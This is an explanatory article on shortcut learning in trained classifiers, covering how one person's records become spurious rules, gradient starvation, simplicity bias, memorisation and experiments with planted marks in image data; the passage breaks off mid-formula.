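# Shortcut learning in trained classifiers: how one individual's past pattern becomes a rule for everyone, and how to detect it

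## What a shortcut is, and how one person's record can become one

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a trained program gives right answers for a reason that holds only in the data its makers collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many of the familiar cases from image recognition under that name, including networks that recognise cows well on grass but fail when a cow is on a beach. Shortcut learning is also called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, was relying on the questioners' faces.

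A person's habit can become a shortcut, just as grass in the background of a photo can. Many datasets record what particular people did or wrote. If one person supplies enough of the examples, or a single example that is unusual enough, the classifier can learn that person's habit as a rule and apply it to everyone. It then makes errors about other people who have only that habit in common with the first person.

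### Classifiers, test sets and scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as medical recordings into ill or healthy, or expense claims into fraudulent or honest. It works from properties of the input called features. A label is the category that someone has recorded for a past case. Developers collect past cases with their labels (the training set) and, rather than write the sorting rule themselves, run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs agree with those labels.

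A program could match the labels in its training set by storing the answers, so that agreement proves little. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases back as a test set, on which the program cannot score well merely by remembering examples, as Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*. They usually split the collected cases at random, which gives an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set, whose cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, such as one of cows on beaches, differs from the training data in some systematic way that the tester has chosen.

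Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. With fraud as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either of them is low (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, 2026). Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one class is rare. In the standard example, given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025), 95% of samples are negative for a disease, so a program that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but finds nobody who is ill.

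Many classifiers output a score instead of a class label, and developers often evaluate them by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. All of these numbers measure a classifier's performance on one particular test set, and a shortcut can raise all of them.

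### Four levels of decision rule

A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its place in a nested series of these rules. Their example is a small neural network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

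The outermost level holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel," which fails even on the training pictures because both shapes contain white pixels. The second level holds the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fail on all other pictures because they rely on accidental properties of the training pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting features. The third level holds the rules that also succeed on an i.i.d. test set, which include judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and judging by location. The fourth and innermost level holds the intended solution, judging by shape, which also works on o.o.d. pictures. A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth.

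The network learned to tell stars from moons by their location. It did very well on new pictures with the old arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions.

Shape and location fitted the training pictures equally well, and the preference for shape came from the people who set the task. The i.i.d. test could not separate the two rules either, because its pictures had the same arrangement. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that validation and test splits often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so scores stay high through model selection and evaluation. An o.o.d. test catches only the rules that its particular change disrupts. For example, pictures with random sizes defeat pixel counting but leave the location rule intact.

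Which shortcuts a model can learn also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, would not have learned this shortcut, though it could still have learned the one about size.

### Core features and spurious features

The taxonomy sorts whole rules. Somebody who has to examine a dataset also needs a way to sort the features that rules draw on, and Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state one compactly. Split the input z into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and let y be the label or other target. The names are right if two conditions hold:

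- in training, z_spurious and y are dependent given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious and y are independent given z_core.

So a person who already knows the core feature can guess the label more accurately by also looking at the spurious one, but only on data like the training data. In deployment, the spurious feature doesn't improve the guess.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a numerical problem. Some of these algorithms compare candidate solutions only by rank, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order doesn't affect how the algorithms behave. For them, the order is core and the spacing is spurious. On ordinary test problems, a model trained on all the usual features had an R² of 0.85 (R² measures how much of the variation in the target the predictions account for). That was nearly twice the 0.45 scored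 by a model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scale in the test problems, the first model, which had learned the shortcut, fell to 0.23, while the restricted model still scored 0.45.

Read strictly, the definition is narrower than common usage. In the stars-and-moons pictures, shape fully determines the label, so location adds no information once shape is known. The first condition therefore fails, even though the network used location. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses a broader definition, which counts as spurious any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. The broader definition is safer for checking classifiers, because nothing in ordinary training makes a model use the core feature first. Under this definition, a core feature predicts the label wherever people use the classifier, while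 a spurious feature predicts it in the collected data but not in use.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. A photograph's background is irrelevant to telling waterbirds from landbirds by their characteristics, but relevant to classifying them by habitat. *Navigating Shortcuts* also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those that arise in data collection, such as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Patterns that come from one individual are mostly of the second kind, and a wider sample of people would weaken them.

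A spurious feature in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, and models trained on the same data can differ in which features they rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show whether any model uses the word. To test for reliance on such cues, they edited them out of the sentences while preserving the relation between each pair, and checked whether the models' predictions changed. The language model BERT depended on nine of ten cues, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, depended on six.

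*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found similar unevenness in AI agents that learn by trial and reward. During training, factual questions carried a marker, and the agents afterwards ran many needless searches on mathematics problems with the same marker. The reverse setup, with marked mathematics problems and a programming tool instead of search, had little effect.

### An invented example: the blue form

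In an invented example, a company has 1,000 past expense claims, 80 labeled fraudulent and 920 labeled honest. One employee filed 60 of the fraudulent claims and no other claims. Those 60 were the only ones on an old blue form, and everybody else used a white one. The company trains a classifier on these claims, and it learns the rule "blue form means fraud".

The rule flags 60 claims, all fraudulent, and misses the other 20 frauds. Precision is 60/60, or 100%. Recall is 60/80, or 75%, which makes F1 about 86%. The rule gets 60 + 920 = 980 claims right, an accuracy of 98%, against 92% for a program that never flags anything. If the company holds back 200 claims at random as a test set, the set will contain about 12 of the blue claims and about 4 of the other frauds, so the scores will be much the same and won't expose the shortcut.

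Then the company gives the blue form to all staff. The next 1,000 claims all come from other employees, and 20 of them are fraudulent. Half of the fraudulent claims and half of the honest ones arrive on blue forms, so the rule flags 500 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent and 490 are honest.

| Rule | Claims | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
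| Blue form means fraud | Past | 60 | 60 | 98% | 100% | 75% |
| Never flag | Past | 0 | 0 | 92% | undefined | 0% |
| Blue form means fraud | New | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Never flag | New | 0 | 0 | 98% | undefined | 0% |

A precision of 2% equals the share of fraud among all the new claims, so the colour of the form no longer helps to identify fraud. Tossing a coin for each claim would do as well on average. The AUC, calculated with the colour as the score and ties counted as half, also drops from 0.875 to 0.5.

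In Tanaka and colleagues' terms, a core feature here might be whether the receipts support the amounts. Some fraudulent claims come with convincing receipts, so in the old claims the colour of the form provided information about fraud beyond what the receipts provided. In the new claims it provides no extra information, as long as the choice of form is unrelated to the receipts and to who cheats.

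The rule described the archive accurately, since all 60 claims on blue forms were fraudulent. The error was to generalize from one employee's record to blue forms in general. No claim in the archive could have corrected it, because no honest person had ever used a blue form. Deleting the employee's name from the data would not have helped, because the blue form would still have identified the employee's claims. Geirhos and colleagues report a comparable failure in a hiring tool that Amazon developed. The tool had learned from past decisions to prefer men, and removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because it could infer gender from other entries such as the names of women's colleges.

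### Four routes from a person to a rule

The blue form combines mechanisms that can also work separately, and they leave different traces in a dataset.

One person's record can become a shortcut when every recording from that person has the same label. If a patient's diagnosis never changes, a classifier can recognise the patient and recall the label, which is easier than learning to recognise the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call this identity confounding. It can easily arise in digital health studies, where a phone often collects many recordings from each participant under a single diagnosis. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, discuss a set of brain recordings labelled for chronic stress in which 14 of the 17 participants have one label throughout. An earlier study's best score on this set was 0.90, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 when no participant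 is in both the training and the test data. The same thing can happen with institutions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

A classifier may also learn a shortcut from a single record, if that record carries a mark found nowhere else in the data. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a face recogniser on photographs that included one of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The model relied on the background in that photograph, but on Blair's face in test photographs of him. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, retell the case in a stronger form, in which the classifier gives a higher likelihood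 of "Tony Blair" to every image with a pink background. The illustration in *Stolen Memories* shows only the reliance on the training photograph. The stronger form is the one that matters for other people, and Yang and colleagues support it with their own experiments, where they planted marks on a handful of training images and measured the effect on images that had never carried them.

The third route is volume. A prolific contributor can supply so much of one class that the contributor's habits, such as a turn of phrase, a favourite subject or a spelling mistake, become typical of the class. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found that two users wrote 65% of the hateful messages in a widely used dataset. The risk depends on the contributor's share of the class. The employee with the blue forms filed 75% of the fraudulent claims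 but only 6% of all claims, which would look harmless in a summary of the whole archive. Other people's labels may vary freely, so a check for constant labels across the dataset can miss this kind of shortcut.

The last group is the annotators, the people who write or label the training examples. Their habits can enter the data even when none of the examples are about them. To build MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or was neutral. If a worker uses the same wording for every contradiction, that wording becomes a cue to the label that has nothing to do with logic. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested MNLI and two question-answering datasets for such effects. Adding the writer's identity to BERT's input raised its accuracy on all three, by 4.2 points on the science questions of OpenBookQA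 and by less than two on the others. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone, with an F1 of 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

When Geva and colleagues then tested on writers who were absent from the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA was up to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On MNLI the changes were small and went in both directions, and the evidence suggested that some writers simply produced harder examples. MNLI has about 400,000 examples from 380 workers, while OpenBookQA has about 5,500 from 84 workers, a few of whom wrote most of the examples. The risk from an annotator's habits seems to depend heavily on the size of the dataset and on how much of it comes from a few people.

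The employee with the blue forms fits three of these descriptions, because that employee's claims all had the same label, carried a mark that nobody else's did, and made up a dominant share of the class. The fourth would apply if one auditor had labelled all the claims from a single office and called every doubtful one fraudulent. The classifier could then learn that office's stationery as a sign of fraud, even if no employee had been dishonest.

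### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

An overfitted model fits its training data but does worse on new data of the same kind. A classifier that had memorised the serial numbers of the fraudulent claims would be perfect on the training set but useless on any other claim. Developers catch this by comparing the training score with the score on an i.i.d. test set. A shortcut passes that comparison because the cue works equally well in both sets when the data are split at random. More data is the usual remedy for overfitting, but it helps with a shortcut only if the new data break the link between cue and label. Another 1,000 claims from the years when only one employee used the blue forms would have confirmed the rule.

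A classifier can learn a shortcut and memorise individual examples at the same time, and the memorisation, which is the milder problem, then hides the shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated data with a core feature and a spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. In some runs they also gave each example its own random noise. Without the noise, the model first learned the spurious feature, then had to shift to the core feature to fit the exceptions. With the noise, it could memorise the exceptions one by one, which brought training error to zero and removed any pressure to learn the core feature. In the expense office, such a classifier would flag blue forms and memorise the other frauds in its training set individually. It would score 100% in training and about 98% on a random test set, and a developer would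 probably attribute the gap to slight overfitting.

Rare marks fit this division less neatly. A pink background that appears in one training picture resembles an overfitting feature because it is an accident of that picture, but learning it barely affects the test score, since a random test set will seldom contain another pink background. With their planted marks, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed on unaltered test images but dropped significantly when they put the mark on all the test images. By the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a model that classifies faces correctly but also reacts to pink behaves like one with a shortcut, since it passes the i.i.d. test and fails the o.o.d. one.

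Whether recognising people raises a classifier's test score depends on how the developer divides the data. A record-wise split assigns individual records at random, so one person's records can land in both the training set and the test set. A label memorised for that person in training is then also correct in the test, which raises the test score. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records in the same set. Memorised labels then don't help with the people in the test set, and the memorisation shows up as an ordinary gap between the training and test scores.

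## Why training prefers the easy cue

A network trained on the stars-and-moons pictures could have learned shape, but it learned location because training favored that cue. Developers train most classifiers by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in many small steps, each in the direction that currently reduces the error fastest. When one cue reduces the error early, little error remains from which the model can learn other cues.

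### One error signal for all features

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, the simplest classifier that developers train this way. An input is a list of feature values x, and its label y is 1 or 0. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s = w·x, and converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The cross-entropy loss for that example is

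L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is near zero when the model gives a high probability to the recorded label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

∂L/∂w = (p − y)x

The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) terms cancel, so the derivative of L with respect to s is p − y. Each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient of L, averaged over the examples. All the features of an example share the factor p − y, called the residual, so the core feature has no error signal of its own.

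With all weights at zero, p is 0.5 for every example and the residual has size 0.5. Suppose the spurious cue then gains enough weight to move the score by 4 in the right direction, giving a margin of 4. For a positive example, p is now 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.982, and the size of the residual has fallen to 0.018. The core feature now receives about 1/28 of the gradient it received at the start, although it still predicts the label just as well.

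Which feature a classifier learns first depends on the feature's scale as well as its accuracy. Suppose both features always agree with the label, but the cue takes the values ±5 and the core feature ±1. Each training step then moves the cue's weight five times as far, and that weight multiplies values five times as large, so the cue contributes 25 times as much to the score. When the margin reaches 4, about 3.85 of it comes from the cue and 0.15 from the core feature. Further training doesn't change these proportions, so the classifier follows the cue on a new case where the two features disagree.

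Suppose the cue is right for 90% of the examples and gives a margin of 4. The exceptions, the 10% where the cue is wrong, then have a score of −4 and a residual of 0.982, and account for about 86% of the remaining error. All of that error pushes the classifier towards the core feature and away from the cue. Exceptions should therefore lead the classifier to learn the core feature, and sometimes they do.

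### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way features found in most examples of a class slow down the learning of features found in few. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Feature i starves feature j if dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j is the fully trained network's response to feature j. This means that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof is for two classes and uses a linear approximation that suits very wide networks.

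In their smallest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the classes interlocked slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary that ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard precautions against overfitting made no difference.

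They also used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colour of the digit agrees with the label for 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but only 10% of the test images. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts at most 75% of them and colour is simply the better predictor in training. More telling is what happened when Pezeshki and colleagues penalised large outputs, which stops the residuals from shrinking so far. Test accuracy rose to 68.4% on the same training images, so the information about shape had been available all along. (They tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, which a developer would not normally have.)

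In a more natural case, the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The standard network correctly classified 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

Pezeshki and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which a network is trained on a chess book where red arrows mark the best moves. If the network follows the arrows, it makes no errors on the book, so it has no errors left to learn chess from. They think learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess.

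### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation explains how the first feature a classifier learns crowds out the rest, but not which feature it learns first. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. By this measure, a feature for which one cut-off separates the classes is simpler than one where the classes alternate in five or seven bands.

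Shah and colleagues built images by stacking two pictures, either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either picture was enough to determine the label, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet four standard image networks trained on the stacked images all used only the digits. When the researchers swapped the digits between test images, the networks' scores were no longer related to the labels, but swapping the vehicles had no effect. The networks also used only the simple feature in artificial data that had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which fully predicted the label.

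Networks can prefer a simple feature even when a more complex one is more accurate. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and left the seven-band features perfect. The networks still relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95% in the test, although the same networks reached 100% once the simple feature was removed. None of the learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values or weight decay settings they tried prevented this. They also proved a version of the result for a network with a single hidden layer. However, all of these datasets were built to contain a sharp gap in simplicity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for natural data.

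*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found similar evidence in less artificial images, using tasks that depend on texture. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad patches of light and dark) even though the many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the label better. The paper attributes this to starvation, meaning that once a network starts to use the broad patches, too little gradient remains for it to learn the fine detail.

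### Geometric and statistical skew

Neither account explains why a classifier would use an imperfect cue when the core feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using only tasks in which a linear classifier could get every label right from the core features alone. They found two ways in which training still picks up the cue.

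Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still achieve a fixed margin on every training example. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on images of digits and everyday objects, that fitting more examples takes larger weights. Using the core features for every example therefore takes large weights. Using the cue for the majority of examples that fit it, and the core features only for the minority that don't, takes much smaller weights, so the maximum-margin classifier does this instead.

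The bounds on the cue's weight depend on r, the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for everybody. If the cue takes the values ±1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the cue changes the score by at least 1.6, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1.

Statistical skew arises because gradient descent is slow to correct its early reliance on an easy cue. Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the cow-and-camel problem to four points, one for each combination of animal and background. The maximum-margin classifier for these points ignores the background, but gradient descent still used it. If the background matches the animal in a share q of the examples, the first steps push the background's weight in proportion to 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 90%. Later steps correct this slowly because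 the remaining errors are small, so the background's influence relative to the animal's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, yet networks trained on them relied more on the cue. This result matters for data about people because a contributor who supplies hundreds of nearly identical records is adding near-duplicates.

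In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the maximum margin. They proved that linear models trained in the usual way can depend more on the shortcut than on a core feature that predicts every label. In the same setting, models that gave every example an equal margin depended only on the core feature.

### Memorisation removes the pressure from exceptions

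The exceptions to a cue keep a large residual until the model gets them right. It can do this by learning the core feature or by memorising each exception from some detail that no other example has.

In a simulation by Bayat and colleagues, the model took the first way when the examples had no random numbers of their own, and the second when they did. In both cases it started with the spurious feature, because Bayat and colleagues had scaled that feature up by a factor of 5.

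They also proved both outcomes for a linear model as the number of examples grows and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks to zero. In both cases the classifier gets every training label right. Without the random numbers it also gets every new label right, but with enough of them and a strong enough cue, it gives new examples whatever label the cue indicates. The theorem requires the cue to agree with the label in only 50.1% of the training examples.

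Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation may not do harm unless the model also memorises. That holds for a model trained to completion, but Nagarajan and colleagues show that reliance on the cue decays only logarithmically during training, so it can last a very long time even when there is nothing to memorise.

Models trained on real images also show signs of using the easy cue for typical examples and memorising the exceptions. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the model's confidence in each training picture depended on having trained on that picture, and found that it depended more for birds on the unusual background.

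*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for where a network stores such exceptions. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, then switched off between one and three neurons (in this network, whole channels) with the largest weights or the largest gradients. Training accuracy on birds with the unusual background changed by up to 11.96 percentage points, compared with at most 2.15 points for birds with the usual one. Test accuracy on the unusual birds stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the neurons stored particular training pictures.

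In one experiment, researchers trained networks further to produce similar internal features with and without the most critical 0.01% of neurons. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 16.87 points for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and by 10.77 points on a dataset of celebrity photographs.

These numbers support a weaker claim than the simulation does. The network had only partly memorised the exceptions, with training accuracy of 47.83% for landbirds on water and 69.64% for waterbirds on land, compared with over 97% for the other two groups. Any interference is more likely to change the network's answer on examples it barely gets right, which might account for some of the contrast. The fine-tuning also changed the loss function and gave more weight to difficult examples, so reduced memorisation may not explain all of the gain.

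### Why more records per person do not help

Memorisation is much easier when the labels belong to people. If a dataset covers N people and each person has the same label throughout, a lookup table with N entries fits every record, however many records each person supplied. The network can tell people apart by their voices, the way they walk or the microphones in their phones.

Adding more recordings from the same people does not remove this lookup from person to label. Once the network can identify a person and output their label, the residual on that person's next recording is already close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing about the disease from it. A new person's recordings produce a large residual until the network either memorises that person's label too or learns something that applies to everybody.

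*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to quantify this trade-off by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the length of the rule, which is fixed, plus the length of the information the rule fails to supply, which grows with every record. When data are scarce, a simple rule gives the shortest description, but with enough records a more accurate rule does, because its accuracy saves more length than its complexity adds.

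The fixed part of a lookup of people grows with the number of people. In an invented example, each entry takes 20 bits, including what the network needs to recognise the person. The core rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2 bits unexplained per record, roughly what remains when a rule is right 97% of the time.

| People | Records each | Records in all | Cost of lookup (bits) | Cost of core rule (bits) |
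|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

The second and third datasets are the same size, but the lookup has the lower total with 50 people and the core rule has the lower total with 500. For 50 people, extra records widen the lookup's advantage. The last row shows that a large dataset can still favor the lookup. At 100 records per person, the core rule's small errors add as much per person as an entry in the lookup, so the lookup's total stays lower however many people join. If the core rule were perfect, it would have the lower total above 100 people, regardless of the number of records.

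One experiment by Marty and colleagues has the same structure, though it used coloured digits rather than people. They added watermarks to the digits from a bank of patterns, which a network had to memorise before it could use the watermarks. The network relied on the digit's shape when it had few images and switched to the watermarks when it had enough. A larger bank delayed the switch because it gave the network more to memorise, as more people would in a lookup. Across all their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Their theory assumes that the network uses one kind of feature at a time, but the real networks shifted gradually.

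A classifier that works as a lookup of individuals has no entry for a new person but must still output a label. It bases that label on whichever stored features the person shares, so a new patient whose phone sounds like a former participant's may receive that participant's diagnosis. Training on more people makes this less likely in a second way, because some of them will share the feature but not the label, like an honest employee with a blue form.

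### Does this hold for large pretrained models?

Most of these results come from networks that started with random weights. Many developers now start with a foundation model trained on broad data and fine-tune it on their own labels. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex core features easier to learn, since the model has already partly learned them. By the same argument, pretraining would also make individual people easier to recognise if the model already represents voices or faces well.

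Transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to learn simple features first. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that learns one feature at a time, starting with the most prominent. They then fine-tuned four language models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters on mathematical problems, repeating the examples that a small model had been slow to learn. Accuracy improved by up to 18% in relative terms. This result is consistent with simplicity bias, but it is only an indirect test, on models far smaller than the leading ones.

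Making a model larger doesn't obviously solve the problem. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), the large version of the forecasting model Chronos produced simple continuations of a series more consistently than the smaller versions did. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested language models on balanced sets of MNLI sentence pairs that shared a superficial property, such as having similar meanings. A model unaffected by the property would predict each label equally often, but the paper reports that large models still predict some labels more often than others.

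Fine-tuning can also leave an old shortcut in place. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a component of a pretrained image model that responded to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. It responded to them in 61.5% of the images before fine-tuning and 62.5% afterwards, including 121 of the original 123 images. The shortcut clearly survived, though the one-point rise is too small to support the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning strengthens it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a general reason for language models: the gradient combines the useful part of the training signal with the merely correlated part, and nothing in the update separates them.

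Other recent work disputes how harmful or inevitable the bias is. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measured it in versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and found that models with a stronger bias tended to do better on out-of-distribution images. One would expect this wherever the simple feature is also the core one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces much of the bias to the network's design rather than to gradient descent. Changing the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input, altered which features the networks used but did not eliminate shortcuts.

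## How few examples from one individual are enough

The shortcuts in the previous section mostly came from cues that appeared in a large share of a class. A single person usually supplies far fewer examples. Even so, in experiments on images, one to three marked examples among at least 50,000 could change the probabilities that a network gave to other images with the same mark. Roughly 10 to 100 marked examples were needed to clearly produce extra wrong answers. Both numbers vary with the mark, the network and chance.

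### The pink background

The best-known case, a training photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, is weak evidence because it consists of a single map. Leino and Fredrikson marked on it the regions of the photograph that most influenced the network's answer.

They only supposed that no other training photograph had such a background, and their account of the case includes no test on pictures of other people with pink backgrounds. To show that the network would mistake a stranger for Blair, a researcher would have to put pink behind other faces and check whether the probability of "Tony Blair" rose. Yang and colleagues ran that kind of test on other images.

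### Planting a mark

Yang and colleagues used three standard image collections. The handwritten digits and clothing collections have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to a few of its training images. Some patterns were small marks, such as a square in a corner, and others were random speckle over the whole image.

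To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test images. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives to the target class for image x, and let x⁺ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x⁺) − f(x) > ε

They set ε to 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for these collections. A score of 0.3 therefore means that the pattern raised the probability of "zero" by more than ten percentage points on 30% of the test images. A network may react to a pattern that was never in its training data, so scores need to be compared with those of networks trained on no marked images.

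With the strongest speckle, three marked images raised the score significantly in all six combinations of collection and target class. In some cases a single image was enough.

The ordinary test showed almost no sign of this. Across all the networks, including those trained on thousands of marked images, accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for digits, 85.9% and 90.3% for clothing, and 87.6% and 89.3% for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the pattern to all test images from the other classes. Part of that fall came from the speckle itself, since strong speckle also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it. Training on marked images lowered accuracy further, starting at around 10 to 100 of them. A tester who looks only at the final labels can therefore miss a cue that has already shifted the probabilities.

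Patterns that altered an image more were easier to learn. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between the size of the alteration and the average score ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. The type of network also mattered. Simple fully connected networks learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 examples, while the larger image networks (ResNets and VGG16) did not learn it. The number of parameters did not explain the difference.

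### Marks in real photographs

A planted square is an artificial cue, so Yang and colleagues also tried natural ones. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn, grass and dim light. In each trial they removed every training photograph from one setting, then put back a few that all belonged to one class. For example, the only autumn pictures left might be of aeroplanes. They would then count how many autumn test pictures of other objects the network labelled "aeroplane".

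Ten photographs had a significant effect in five of the nine trials. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results in nine trials. In the trials with dim light and grass, 100 photographs had a significant effect every time. Pretraining the network on a large general collection of images did not prevent the shortcut.

This design resembles the expense office, where nobody else used a blue form. It also makes the shortcut easier to learn, because the researchers had removed every counterexample. In most real collections, a few other people would share an autumn background, and their pictures would weaken the link between that background and one person.

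### Why the effect starts so abruptly

Yang and colleagues explain the sudden onset with linear regression on two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one part for the core feature and another for the mark. A share γ of the positive examples carries the mark, and no negative example does. Let B be the squared length of the mark, and let v be the variance of the random noise in the mark's part of the input plus the strength of any weight decay. For small γ, adding the mark to a new example raises the model's output by about

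R × (γB/2) / (v + γB/2)

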